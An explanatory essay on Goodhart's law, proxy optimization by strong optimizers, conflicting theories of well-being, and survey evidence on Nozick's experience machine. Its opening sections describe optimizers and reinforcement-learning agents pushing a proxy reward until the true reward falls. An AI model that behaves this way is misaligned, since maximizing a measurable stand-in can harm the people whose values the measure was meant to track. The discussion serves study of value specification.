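# Thought experiments about optimized worlds on which human value judgments give no clear verdict

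## Goodhart's law, strong optimizers and what counts as a verdict

A thought experiment about an optimized world describes what would happen if a very capable agent shaped people's lives, or all the matter within its reach, to score as high as possible on some measure of value. In one case, a machine feeds its user pleasant experiences for life. In another, a computer runs millions of copies of a single mind. In a third, an engineer gives people exactly the desires that their circumstances already satisfy. Nobody has lived in such a world, and people who think about one often disagree with each other or change their answers when the question is reworded. These inconsistencies are a practical difficulty as well as a philosophical one, because human judgment is most of the evidence about whether such a world would be good.

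### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a guide once people use it to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) quotes him as saying that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The more familiar version is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes that version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

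*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses school exams as an example. Students who know more tend to get higher marks, so marks are some evidence of knowledge. But if the marks matter enough, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. The mark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the school wants. A Goodhart failure is an outcome that scores very well on a proxy and badly on what the proxy stood for.

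Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart failures. One requires someone to tamper with causes, and another requires a rival to game the measure. The other two, regressional and extremal Goodhart, require only selection by score, and they are the ones that matter for optimized worlds.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score M is the true goal G plus an error. An option can have a high M because its G is high or because its error is, so picking the option with the highest M partly selects for lucky errors. This happens with every imperfect measure. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates the size of the effect when the error is independent of the goal. The best-scoring of N options beats the average on the proxy by an amount proportional to √(2 ln N). If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, a share ρ² of that advantage is a gain in G and the remaining 1 − ρ²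 is error.

If scores follow a bell curve and the proxy is fairly good, with a correlation of 0.8, then by this formula the best of a million options scores about 5.3 standard deviations above average on the proxy, of which 1.9 are error. The best of a trillion scores about 7.4 above average, with 2.7 of error. The chosen option is worth less than its score suggests, and the shortfall grows as the search widens. But the real gain also grows, from 3.4 to 4.8, so this kind of error disappoints people without harming them.

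How far that comfort extends depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative among the top scores, and maximizing the proxy harms the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sorts such results into a benign regime, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimizing stays useful, a weak one, in which optimizing becomes useless, and a strong one, in which it does damage. These proofs often assume that goal and error are independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and find that dependence does not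 change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. With a heavy-tailed error, they construct a case of over-optimization. The theorems give the conditions under which optimizing a proxy fails, but nobody has measured the error in a proxy such as reported happiness across imagined worlds, so nobody knows whether those conditions hold there.

Extremal Goodhart arises because worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ from all the worlds in which anyone checked the proxy against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can take. Below that limit, the readings vary regularly with storm damage, and an engineer could learn the rule perfectly, but above it the rule fails. A learned rule can also be only approximately right within the observed range. A curve may look straight there because the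 terms that bend it are tiny, then bend sharply further out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between proxy and value in some reference set of outcomes does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected value. It adds that this does not mean every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimization always makes the outcome worse, since the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

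### Why a strong optimizer gets there and people mostly do not

A strong optimizer is a system that can search very many possible worlds and bring about the one that scores highest on its objective. Both abilities matter. Someone choosing a job compares perhaps a dozen offers, which differ in familiar ways such as colleagues, hours and commute. The experience of millions of people has tested how well salary or status goes with a good life within that range. Even a government with a badly chosen target picks among policies that some official thought of, carries them out slowly, and hears complaints along the way.

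A strong optimizer has none of these limits, and nothing keeps it close to the present world. Nobody produced the present world by maximizing reported happiness or anything else, so it would be a strange coincidence if the highest-scoring world looked much like it. In the highest-scoring world, some ordinary quantity has most likely reached its physical limit.

Karwowski and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in thousands of small artificial decision problems, such as grids to cross and trees to descend. They gave each problem a true reward and a series of proxies at varying distances from it, then trained simulated agents on the proxies with increasing pressure. At first both rewards usually rise together. Once the agent's behaviour reaches the boundary of what the problem allows, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that boundary, which may lower the true reward. The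 true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. These were toy problems, however, in which the researchers had defined the true reward themselves and could measure it at every point.

### What the score is supposed to stand for

Nobody has such a table of values for human lives. In Manheim and Garrabrant's notation, the goal is a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the world. People roughly agree on what the function measures for exams, but for lives philosophers have three standard theories of well-being, that is, of what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for that person. On the desire-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are met, whether or not she ever finds out. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, usually including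 knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people even if they neither want nor enjoy them.

In ordinary life the three theories are hard to tell apart, because people mostly enjoy getting what they want, and friendship is high among the things they want and enjoy. A pleasure meter would therefore be a decent proxy under all three, and even a century of readings would do little to show which theory is right. In a world optimized to maximize the meter's reading, the theories would disagree, and the hedonist might see the best possible world where the objective-list theorist sees an empty one. Whether anyone can call such a world a Goodhart failure without a true objective to measure it against is a separate question. Either way, we should start with how people judge the world when someone describes it to them.

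### Five patterns of judgment

A verdict is a judgment that an outcome is good or bad, or better or worse than another. Answers to a thought experiment can fall into five patterns.

- A stable verdict is one that most people share and that survives rewording of the case. A world in which everyone is in agony is worse than one in which everyone is well.
- A divided verdict is one on which different people judge firmly and in opposite directions, as they do about the death penalty.
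- A conflicted verdict sits inside one person, who feels pulled both ways or rejects every option on offer. A doctor with one dose and two dying patients may think that she will do wrong whichever she treats.
- An unstable verdict changes with the wording, the order of questions or the starting point. Someone approves a treatment that will save 200 of 600 patients, then turns it down on hearing that 400 of the 600 will die.
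- An absent verdict means that people have no judgment to report, or hold that nothing settles the question. Few have any view on whether a lifeless galaxy would be better with one more star.

A headline percentage isn't enough to tell these cases apart. A stable verdict requires a large majority that holds when the scenario is described differently, and researchers can test that only by giving different wordings to randomly chosen groups. If the verdict is unstable, the groups' answers will differ by more than chance would explain. An even split suggests a divided verdict, but people answering at random would also split evenly. To rule that out, researchers have to ask how confident people are, or repeat the question a month later and check whether they give the same answers. Conflict is the easiest to miss, because a yes-or-no format records someone who is torn 51 to 49 as a plain yes.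 It shows only if the form allows answers like "both" or "neither", or lets people write comments. Many neutral answers and skipped questions usually indicate an absent verdict, though conflicted people choose neutral answers too.

Thought experiments stipulate, for example, that a pill has no side effects or that a machine never breaks down. If a respondent refuses the pill because of its side effects, she has judged a different, more realistic case, and her answer is not evidence about the case as described. With enough such answers, a majority could seem to have reached a stable verdict about an extreme world when they have reached a sensible one about the ordinary world. Counting yes and no answers can't reveal this, so studies that ask for reasons, or check whether people accepted the stipulations, deserve more weight than studies that only count answers.

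### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed professional philosophers about several of the cases in October and November 2020. The target group was made up of 6,112 faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and 1,573 people elsewhere who publish in English. Of these 7,685 people, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, everyone received 40 main questions and some of 60 additional ones, and could choose to answer the rest.

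Respondents could "accept" an answer, "lean toward" it, combine answers, write in an alternative, or choose a neutral option. The published percentages combine acceptance and leaning, and exclude people who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. For instance, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 45% of 1,113 respondents would choose immortality and 41% would not. Opinion looks divided, but the combined figures do not show how many on either side were sure. On well-being, 53% favoured an objective list, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism, so none of the three theories is the settled view of the profession.

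The respondents were also not fully representative of the target group. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among them, and women were under-represented. Correcting for gender and specialism moved few results by more than three percentage points, but the correction could not account for unrecorded traits, which may well include a taste for strange hypothetical cases. Four in five respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking philosophy departments. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept as reasonable the complaint that the questions also lean towards that tradition.

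For sorting verdicts, the brevity of the questions is a more serious limit. The immortality question is one word followed by "would you choose it?", with no details about whether one ages, can change one's mind, or has company. Bourget and Chalmers say they left the details of another case, the experience machine, to the reader. Philosophers may therefore have had different cases in mind, whether or not their answers agreed. Each question also had only one wording. Among people who took part in both 2009 and 2020, most answers shifted by less than two points overall. This suggests that philosophers seldom change their minds about a familiar wording, but it doesn't show how they would respond to an unfamiliar one.

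### "I do not know" and "nothing settles it"

Someone without a verdict may think there is an answer she has not found, or that there is none to find. If there is an answer, it makes sense to wait and learn more before building anything irreversible. If there is none, waiting will not produce one, and people have to decide on other grounds.

The 2009 PhilPapers survey offered "Agnostic/undecided" and "There is no fact of the matter" as separate choices, along with an option for questions too unclear to answer. The 2020 survey counted the same three answers as neutral. The headline tables, however, combine all three into "other", and the weighted scores that PhilPapers uses to compare the two surveys count full acceptance as 100, rejection as 0 and each neutral answer as 50. A score of 50 could therefore come from philosophers who are all undecided, who all think there is no fact of the matter,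 or who are evenly split between full acceptance and rejection.

Even with better tables, a survey answer would record only what a person believes about a question. A respondent can tick "agnostic" when there is nothing to know, or "no fact of the matter" because she gave up early. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact to know even in mathematics, where one might expect the matter to be clearer. The survey asked whether the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, has a determinate truth value. Of the philosophers who answered, 38% said that it does, 29% said that it does not, and 34% gave some other reply. More people skipped the question or said they were unfamiliar with it (632) than answered it (478). An interviewer can learn a little more by supplying every fact that a respondent asks for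 and seeing whether she then reaches a verdict. If she doesn't, the reason may lie with her or with the question, and deciding which requires an argument about the concepts involved.

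## Why concepts learned on ordinary cases may not settle extreme ones

A person may have no verdict on a strange world because of how she learned the words she would use to judge it. Scott Alexander (2018), a psychiatrist and blogger, develops this idea in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. He notes that grip strength and arm strength usually go together, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. The word "strong" covers both. Mike Tyson is clearly stronger than an 80-year-old woman, but if one champion has the better arm and another the better grip, it is much less clear who is stronger.

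Alexander thinks happiness works the same way. When researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Scandinavian countries come out on top. Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire who spends his days surfing with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. A child learns the word "happy" from comparisons like that one. She can't tell from them whether it refers to satisfaction with life or to positive emotion, because the millionaire has more of both. When she later hears of a satisfied but seldom cheerful Finn and a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she and someone who learned from the same examples may disagree about which is happier. The two learners might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that they mean slightly different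 things.

Alexander extends this to morality. In steps, the argument is:

1. People learn moral concepts from ordinary cases, such as stealing from the poor or giving to charity.
2. Several different rules give the accepted answers in those cases.
3. In extreme cases the rules give very different answers.
4. Nothing in what people learned picks out one rule as the one they meant all along.
5. So what people mean by "good" does not settle which extreme world is better.

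His examples are caricatures. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, and religious moralists both approve of charity. But he suggests that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism requires filling the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality requires everyone to sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He doubts that his comparison with strength fits these cases, because a person with a great grip still has a fairly good arm, whereas the religious moralist would find a universe of euphoric nervous tissue abominable rather than second best. He prefers a comparison with the San Francisco Bay Area's transit map. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so passengers travelling within that stretch can take any of them. Beyond it, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

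The argument so far implies that people on different lines will reach different verdicts. Alexander also expects conflict within one person. He says his own principle is something like following all the lines at once, so a world at the end of any single line "seems repugnant even to me". Utilitarianism works well enough while creating and destroying people is hard. Once it is easy, one version implies that we should create as many happy people as possible, and another that we should create none, to prevent suffering. He finds both awful.

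### Three rules that agree on ordinary lives

An invented example shows how a small difference between rules can become large. Suppose the value of a life depends only on its pleasure p and its meaning m, which both range from 0 to 10 in ordinary lives. The value is 0.6p + 0.4m under rule A, 0.4p + 0.6m under rule B, and the lower of p and m under rule C.

| World (p, m) | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
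|---|---|---|---|
| Hard life (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary life (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All pleasure (100, 0) | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| All meaning (0, 100) | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Even mixture (50, 50) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The scores from A and B differ by 0.2 × (p − m). For a life with pleasure 8 and meaning 7, the difference is 0.2, too small to notice. In the all-pleasure world, it is 20. A and B both score the two one-sided worlds far above ordinary life, but they rank those worlds in opposite orders. Under C, both worlds are worse than even the hard life. Someone who had only judged lives with about as much meaning as pleasure could not tell which of the three rules she had been following.

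Suppose a strong optimizer has 100 points to divide between pleasure and meaning. It puts everything into pleasure if it maximizes A, puts everything into meaning if it maximizes B, and splits the points evenly if it maximizes C. Moving a fifth of the weight from one good to the other reverses the allocation.

The example assumes that ordinary lives contain similar amounts of both goods. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes this. It quotes the head of a start-up who describes nearly unbearable pressure and great passion for the work, and a war veteran who both hated and loved the war. In such cases, meaning seems to increase as pleasant feeling decreases. When the critic adds more kinds of experience to the graph, the pattern disappears. The critic concludes that nobody can survey every way of living, so people plot the points that suit their story.

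If that is right, people have had more practice with these choices than Alexander allows. Someone who has chosen between a pleasant life at (8, 5) and a meaningful one at (5, 8) has learned something about her weights, since the pleasant life scores higher under A, by 6.8 to 6.2, and lower under B by the same margin. This weakens the claim that ordinary life leaves the weights open. But such choices can't show whether her weights stay the same when p reaches 100. A rule that matches A up to 10 and adds nothing for further pleasure would fit all her choices as well as A does.

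Some philosophers would object to any talk of rules. In the PhilPapers survey, 55% of the 984 who answered favoured moral generalism, the view that morality depends on general principles, and 34% favoured particularism, which denies this. A particularist can reject Alexander's account of how people judge, but she still has to explain what guides her in a world unlike any she has seen, and she can't simply extend a rule to it.

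### When there is nothing for the concept to apply to

Rules A, B and C at least give every world a score, but in another kind of failure there is nothing to score. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a machine that fires a laser at anything blue, argues that the machine isn't minimizing anything because it merely runs its program. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, gave the robot a real goal in a version quoted by a commenter on the essay. This robot models the world as a flat grid of cells, each with its own colour. It predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and its utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each state of the world, counts blue cells as bad.

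Wei Dai asks what the robot "actually wants", since its goal refers to a grid of cells with intrinsic colours and the real world is not such a grid. The commenter offers a human equivalent, in which someone cares about the total happiness in the universe and there turns out to be no such total. A person torn between rules A and B has two answers and could act on either, but the robot's formula has no inputs, so choosing better weights would not help.

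In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) named this problem and proposed a way to translate the goal. An agent's "ontology" is its model of what the world contains. Let U be the utility function on the old model's states, and let φ be a map that matches each state of the new model with states of the old one. The value of a new state x is U(φ(x)), or the average of U over the possible matches if φ gives only probabilities. A search program adjusts φ and a second map in the opposite direction until each model, translated through them, predicts the other's sensor readings and the effects of actions as closely as possible.

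De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and aims to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the goal carried over unchanged. But it matched the new middle square to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third square with probability 0.496. If the goal had been to stand on the second square, the same map would have given the middle square about half the full value, and the method offers no way to check whether half is right. The original goal was easy to translate because a corridor has a right-hand end however many squares it contains. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

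In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai argues that people are in a similar position. Their everyday model divides the world into oneself, other people and dumb matter, and it treats pain as belonging to a person. Nothing in physics marks pain as belonging to anyone. People cope by keeping the everyday model and borrowing from physics when they need it. Wei Dai doubts that this would still work if people existed in huge numbers of copies or merged into group minds without clear boundaries. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no good translation between the two models.

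*Rescuing the utility function*, from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment and mathematics, is more optimistic. It asks readers to imagine that people value warmth for its own sake and then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Continuing to value heat, now understood as moving particles, is more sensible than despairing because the universe contains no basic "heat". By default, a valued thing's components inherit its value. This works when there is one clear successor. If people had always counted the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth, they would have to decide whether to value both, because the default does not settle that. Arbital also concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as consistent, so its case for keeping the old value relies on people still caring about warmth.

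### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a related problem, open texture, in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither its established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. It is unclear whether this would be an extraordinary cat or a new species. People have always taken for granted that cats don't do these things, so they never needed a rule for whether "cat" applies to an animal that does.

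Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. Anyone can make a vague word such as "tall" precise by choosing a height, but nobody knows in advance where the gap in an open-textured word will appear. "Mother" was precise enough until technology allowed one woman to provide the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Shapiro and Roberts mention that speakers can decide the new case, let the word have more than one sense, or coin terms such as "gestational mother".

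Those remedies are less useful for "good" than for "mother". When the three women disagree about who should raise the child, new vocabulary describes the dispute more clearly but doesn't resolve it. Similarly, people could call the all-pleasure world "hedonically good" and the all-meaning world "meaningfully good", but they would still have to decide which to build, if either.

A speaker may also hesitate over a case that the word's meaning already settles. Ben-Yami (2025) complains that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. A person who doesn't know what to call the giant cat might be missing a fact about cats. Many philosophers think words for natural kinds work this way. People used the word "gold" for centuries before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and on this view it referred to the same element all along, including in samples they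 would have misclassified. Scientists later discovered where the boundary lay, which people had not needed to know to learn the word.

### The realist reply

Moral realists think there are moral facts to discover. If "good" refers to such facts the way "gold" refers to a metal, the right rule exists whether or not any childhood example pointed to it, and Alexander's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. He accepts this, and says the problem arises only for people like him who think ethics depends on their own conception of morality. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of 1,719 philosophers favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism, so most of them could give this reply.

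The 62% disagree about how moral facts fix the meaning of "good". On a more detailed question, 32% of 1,024 respondents favoured naturalist realism and 27% non-naturalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, naturalists hold that people can investigate moral facts by broadly scientific methods, but agree much less about what people can learn from those methods. Their position is closest to the comparison with gold, and faces a well-known objection called Moral Twin Earth.

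*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* sets out an objection from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Two communities use "good" to guide their choices and feelings in the same way, but they follow different rules, and only one approves of killing an innocent person to save many lives. If "good" referred to whatever property governs its use in each community, as "water" arguably does, the two communities would be talking about different things. Yet they seem to disagree about the same thing. Some naturalists answer that certain properties are so fundamental that people can easily refer to them, even if they often misapply the word. Both communities could then mean the same property, and one would be wrong about it.

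Even if this answer succeeds, it explains only how people could refer to the right rule, not how they could know which rule it is. A realist who learned from lives near (7, 7) has evidence that fits A, B and C equally well, so she can believe that one of them is correct without knowing which. She can at least attribute her lack of a verdict to ignorance, but like Alexander, she can't yet tell an optimizer what to build.

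### Horror at both extremes

People's reactions to extreme worlds may be the missing evidence. One commenter on Alexander's essay asks why, if he had no real moral system, he would be disgusted by both the crowded universe and the empty one. Someone without a system should accept whichever came to mind first, so the commenter concludes that the disgust comes from a moral system.

Another commenter, gjm, replies that people react to everything put in front of them, but an immediate reaction is not yet a considered judgment. Someone may feel much worse about killing cute animals than ugly ones and, after some thought, decide that cuteness is irrelevant. On some questions, her conclusion might even depend on trivial details such as her mood. In that case, gjm would hesitate to say that she had a real opinion, however strongly she felt when she answered.

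The disgusted person could have a definite system such as Rule C, which gives both one-sided worlds a score of 0. But someone with two incompatible rules and no way to combine them would feel the same disgust. Asking about mixtures could help tell these people apart. Under C, a world at (100, 10) scores 10 and is better than ordinary life, which scores 7, and a world at (50, 50) is better still. Someone who gives those rankings firmly, and repeats them when the questions are reworded, has something like a system, while someone who is again unable to judge as soon as the worlds become unfamiliar probably does not.

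Some people might be unable to rank two worlds however long they thought about it. The first commenter would say that these people judge the worlds to be incomparable. gjm sees little difference between this and saying that there is no fact about which world they prefer, but he stresses that "incomparable" does not mean "equally good". Suppose someone can't rank an empty world against either of two populated worlds, but is sure that the populated world with the higher share of happy people is better than the other. No single score can represent her view, because giving the empty world the same score as each populated world would also give the populated worlds the same score as each other. An optimizer that maximizes one number would therefore have to add a ranking that she does not have.

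### Convergence and caution

How often people will find themselves in this position is partly an empirical question. Some correlations hold even in extreme cases, and human brains are very similar. Modern life is already extreme compared with the environment in which people evolved, yet people have come to agree on a good deal, including that slavery is wrong. Moral views may therefore keep agreeing in much more extreme cases than Alexander expects, and people who still disagree can bargain or live in different places under different rules.

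History supports this hope only in part. People who lived through past changes had generations to revise their concepts, whereas a strong optimizer might go straight to the extreme case. People with different starting points or ways of reflecting might also settle on different values. This is especially likely if they don't already have a complete set of values to discover.

Commenters on the essay suggest two ways to act without first finding the right rule. One is to keep the world within the range where moral judgment works, and to extend that range slowly. The other is to collect all the plausible rules, scale them so that they roughly agree about ordinary life, and choose the option whose lowest score under any rule is highest. With 100 points to divide and rules A, B and C, this procedure selects the even mixture, which scores 50 under all three. As long as ordinary life remains one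 of the options, the result can't be worse than ordinary life under any rule on the list. This guarantee doesn't cover rules that nobody thought to include. If people also care about freedom, for example, the even mixture could still score 50 under all three rules while being a very pleasant and meaningful prison.

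## The experience machine

The best-known case of a life with a great deal of pleasure and little else is in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give its user any experience she wants. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks experiences from a large library two years at a time, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to make each new selection. While she is inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them.

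Nozick thinks we would not use the machine, for three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or witty, so Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines them to a world that people have made, with no contact with any deeper reality.

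He then adds machines that would remove some of these complaints. A transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be. Nozick thinks nobody would use it and then climb into the tank, so people must care about more than their experiences and their character. A result machine brings about in the world whatever its user would have achieved. He still objects that the machines live people's lives for them. He suggests that people want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

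In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick retold the story and closed several loopholes. The user enters the machine for the rest of her life, without breaks, and forgets having chosen it. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device supplies surprises. Nozick also made the question more exact by asking whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, rather than whether it would be better than a life of torture. In one variant, everyone floats in the same tank and shares a single coordinated illusion, which is roughly what a strong optimizer might build if it maximized how good people's lives feel. Nozick finds the shared tank less objectionable than the private one, but still objectionable.

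### The argument against hedonism

*The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) reduces the objection to hedonism to two premises: plugging in would not be best for a person, and hedonism entails that it would be. It follows that hedonism is false. On Bramble's reading, Nozick doesn't argue for the first premise. He asks readers to imagine the choice only because doing so makes the premise vivid. Nozick thinks contact with reality is important whether or not people want it, and that they want it because it is important. He says he is not arguing that the machine is bad because people don't want it.

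Surveys of what people would choose can't prove the first premise. Most people value wealth, and it doesn't follow that everyone should. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument is more convincing as an inference to the best explanation. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. If only experiences affect how well a person's life goes, a life in the machine is at least as good for her as any other.
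2. Most people who consider the machine would refuse it.
3. They are not refusing because of a bias, or because of something the story rules out, such as a breakdown.
4. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
5. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that it really is good for them.
6. So something other than experience affects how well a person's life goes, and hedonism is false.

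A hedonist can dispute the argument's first step. Fred Feldman, a philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, has proposed a version in which a pleasure adds more to a life if it is about something true. The machine's pleasures are mostly about things that aren't happening, so they might count for less. This version keeps the name "hedonism" but lets facts outside the mind affect well-being, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

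Another way to deny step 1 is to say that the user doesn't survive. Christopher Belshaw points out that an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust as a novelist would find this odd, so the machine would have to change much more of her mind than her memory of plugging in. Perhaps someone else would wake up in the tank. But Nozick's story implies that the user survives, and Bramble notes that it also seems bad for a person if somebody plugs her in while she sleeps, when she has no memory of a decision for the machine to erase.

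Step 5 also has critics. Matthew Silverstein suggests that people acquire a strong desire to keep track of reality because that desire usually leads to happiness. Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who cared about honesty and real accomplishment had more descendants. In either case, people could care about reality without its being good for them in itself. Bramble replies that wanting something is different from feeling that it is good for everyone, and asks how the desire would lead to the feeling. He finds it intuitive that plugging in is not best, but doubts that he has the desire Silverstein describes.

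### How many people refuse

The largest sample comes from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine, 13% said they would, and 10% gave another answer. Those who would enter are not necessarily the same people as the 13% who favoured hedonism. A hedonist might stay out for her family's sake, and a philosopher who thinks that what matters is getting what one wants might enter because she wants to.

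For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, in August 2012. Each student answered one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who received Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality and 16% chose the machine. The marketing and philosophy students' answers did not differ by more than chance could explain.

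Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 29% of their participants accepted. When they offered people a pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose to 53%. The tank and electrodes may well put people off, but the pill also differs in that it changes how its user feels about the world without replacing the world she perceives, so she keeps her real friends and job. The 53% may therefore have accepted inappropriate feelings without being willing to accept a false world. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference affected people's choices.

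The minorities who would plug in are a problem for the desire-satisfaction view, a rival of hedonism. Philosophers usually think this view is safe from Nozick's objection, since most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. But the view also implies that the machine is good for someone who wants to plug in. Anyone who thinks life in the machine is bad even for volunteers can't use desire satisfaction to explain why.

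### Refusals that don't accept the story

Some people who refuse the experience machine are imagining a different machine from the one Nozick described. When Weijers read his students' explanations, he classed 34% of those who chose reality as resisting a stipulation, for example by worrying that the machine would fail or that life in it would hold no surprises. He attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, because those students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this second category, with good reason. Nozick himself objected partly to the machine's artificial world, so a student who calls it unnatural may have understood him correctly.

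Guido Löhr compared philosophers with laypeople in 2018. Among those who chose reality, he found failures of one sort or the other in 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", although the question was about what would be best for the person plugging in. Philosophers also gave inconsistent answers across versions of the case, only slightly less often than laypeople did. Their training seems to help very little, and it may have taught them the standard textbook answer.

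A rough calculation suggests that these failures don't account for the majority. Of Weijers's 66 students who chose reality, about 37 remain after removing everyone he faulted, assuming the two groups don't overlap. Only 13 chose the machine, so the ratio is still almost three to one in favor of reality. The calculation favors the machine in one respect, because it removes nobody on that side for misreading the case. It also takes written explanations at face value, though a student may feel uneasy about the tank first and then look for a reason, and "it might break" is easy to think of.

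Weijers also rewrote the scenario to deal with the misunderstandings directly. In the new version, respondents were to imagine that they had already tried the machine and knew what it was like. The change raised the share choosing the machine by about 16 percentage points, but only to roughly a third.

### Reversing the starting point

A person who refuses the machine is also keeping the life she has, so her refusal may reflect status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. Psychologists have found this bias in much more ordinary choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other at no cost. Only about 10% swapped. In a study of electricity customers, one group had reliable, expensive power and the other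 had cheaper power with more interruptions. When they were offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

One can test whether the same thing happens with the machine by asking people to imagine they are already inside it. Adam Kolber proposed this in 1994, and Felipe De Brigard tried it on undergraduates in a paper published in 2010. Ross (2022), in *A Response to The Experience Machine*, quotes the story that the students read. A man called Mr Smith comes to your door and explains that your brain was put in an experience machine by mistake, in place of someone else's, and that everything you remember came from a program designed to give you pleasure. You can stay and forget this conversation, or go back to your real life.

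De Brigard varied what Mr Smith says about that real life. He tested the first three versions on 24 students each and added the fourth in a further experiment.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose reality | Stayed in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Not at all like the life so far | 41% | 59% |

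Writers on the subject often quote only the 13%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, gives it as the share who chose reality in the reversed case but does not mention that reality there meant prison in West Virginia. Someone could prefer a happy life in a machine to that prison without being attached to the status quo or indifferent to reality. Nozick expressly set aside comparisons with dire alternatives.

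The first row is the fairest comparison with Nozick's original. Suppose everyone either chooses reality wherever they start, chooses the machine wherever they start, or stays put. In Weijers's test of the original case, 16% left reality for the machine. In De Brigard's reversed case, 54% left the machine for reality. That leaves 30% who stay put. Using the 13% from the prison story instead of the 54% would give 71%, so the choice of vignette more than doubles the apparent size of the bias.

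Even the 30% is only a rough guess, because the two experiments used different students and different stories. With 24 people in a group, chance alone could move a result of 54% by about 20 points either way, and the gap between the first row and the Monaco row is one student. Half the students turned down a life that was both real and rich, which supports De Brigard's reading because it is hard to explain if people care greatly about reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still holds that psychological factors, including risk aversion and status quo bias, may explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. Not all of this caution has to be a mistake, since a person can reasonably be wary of a life she knows nothing about.

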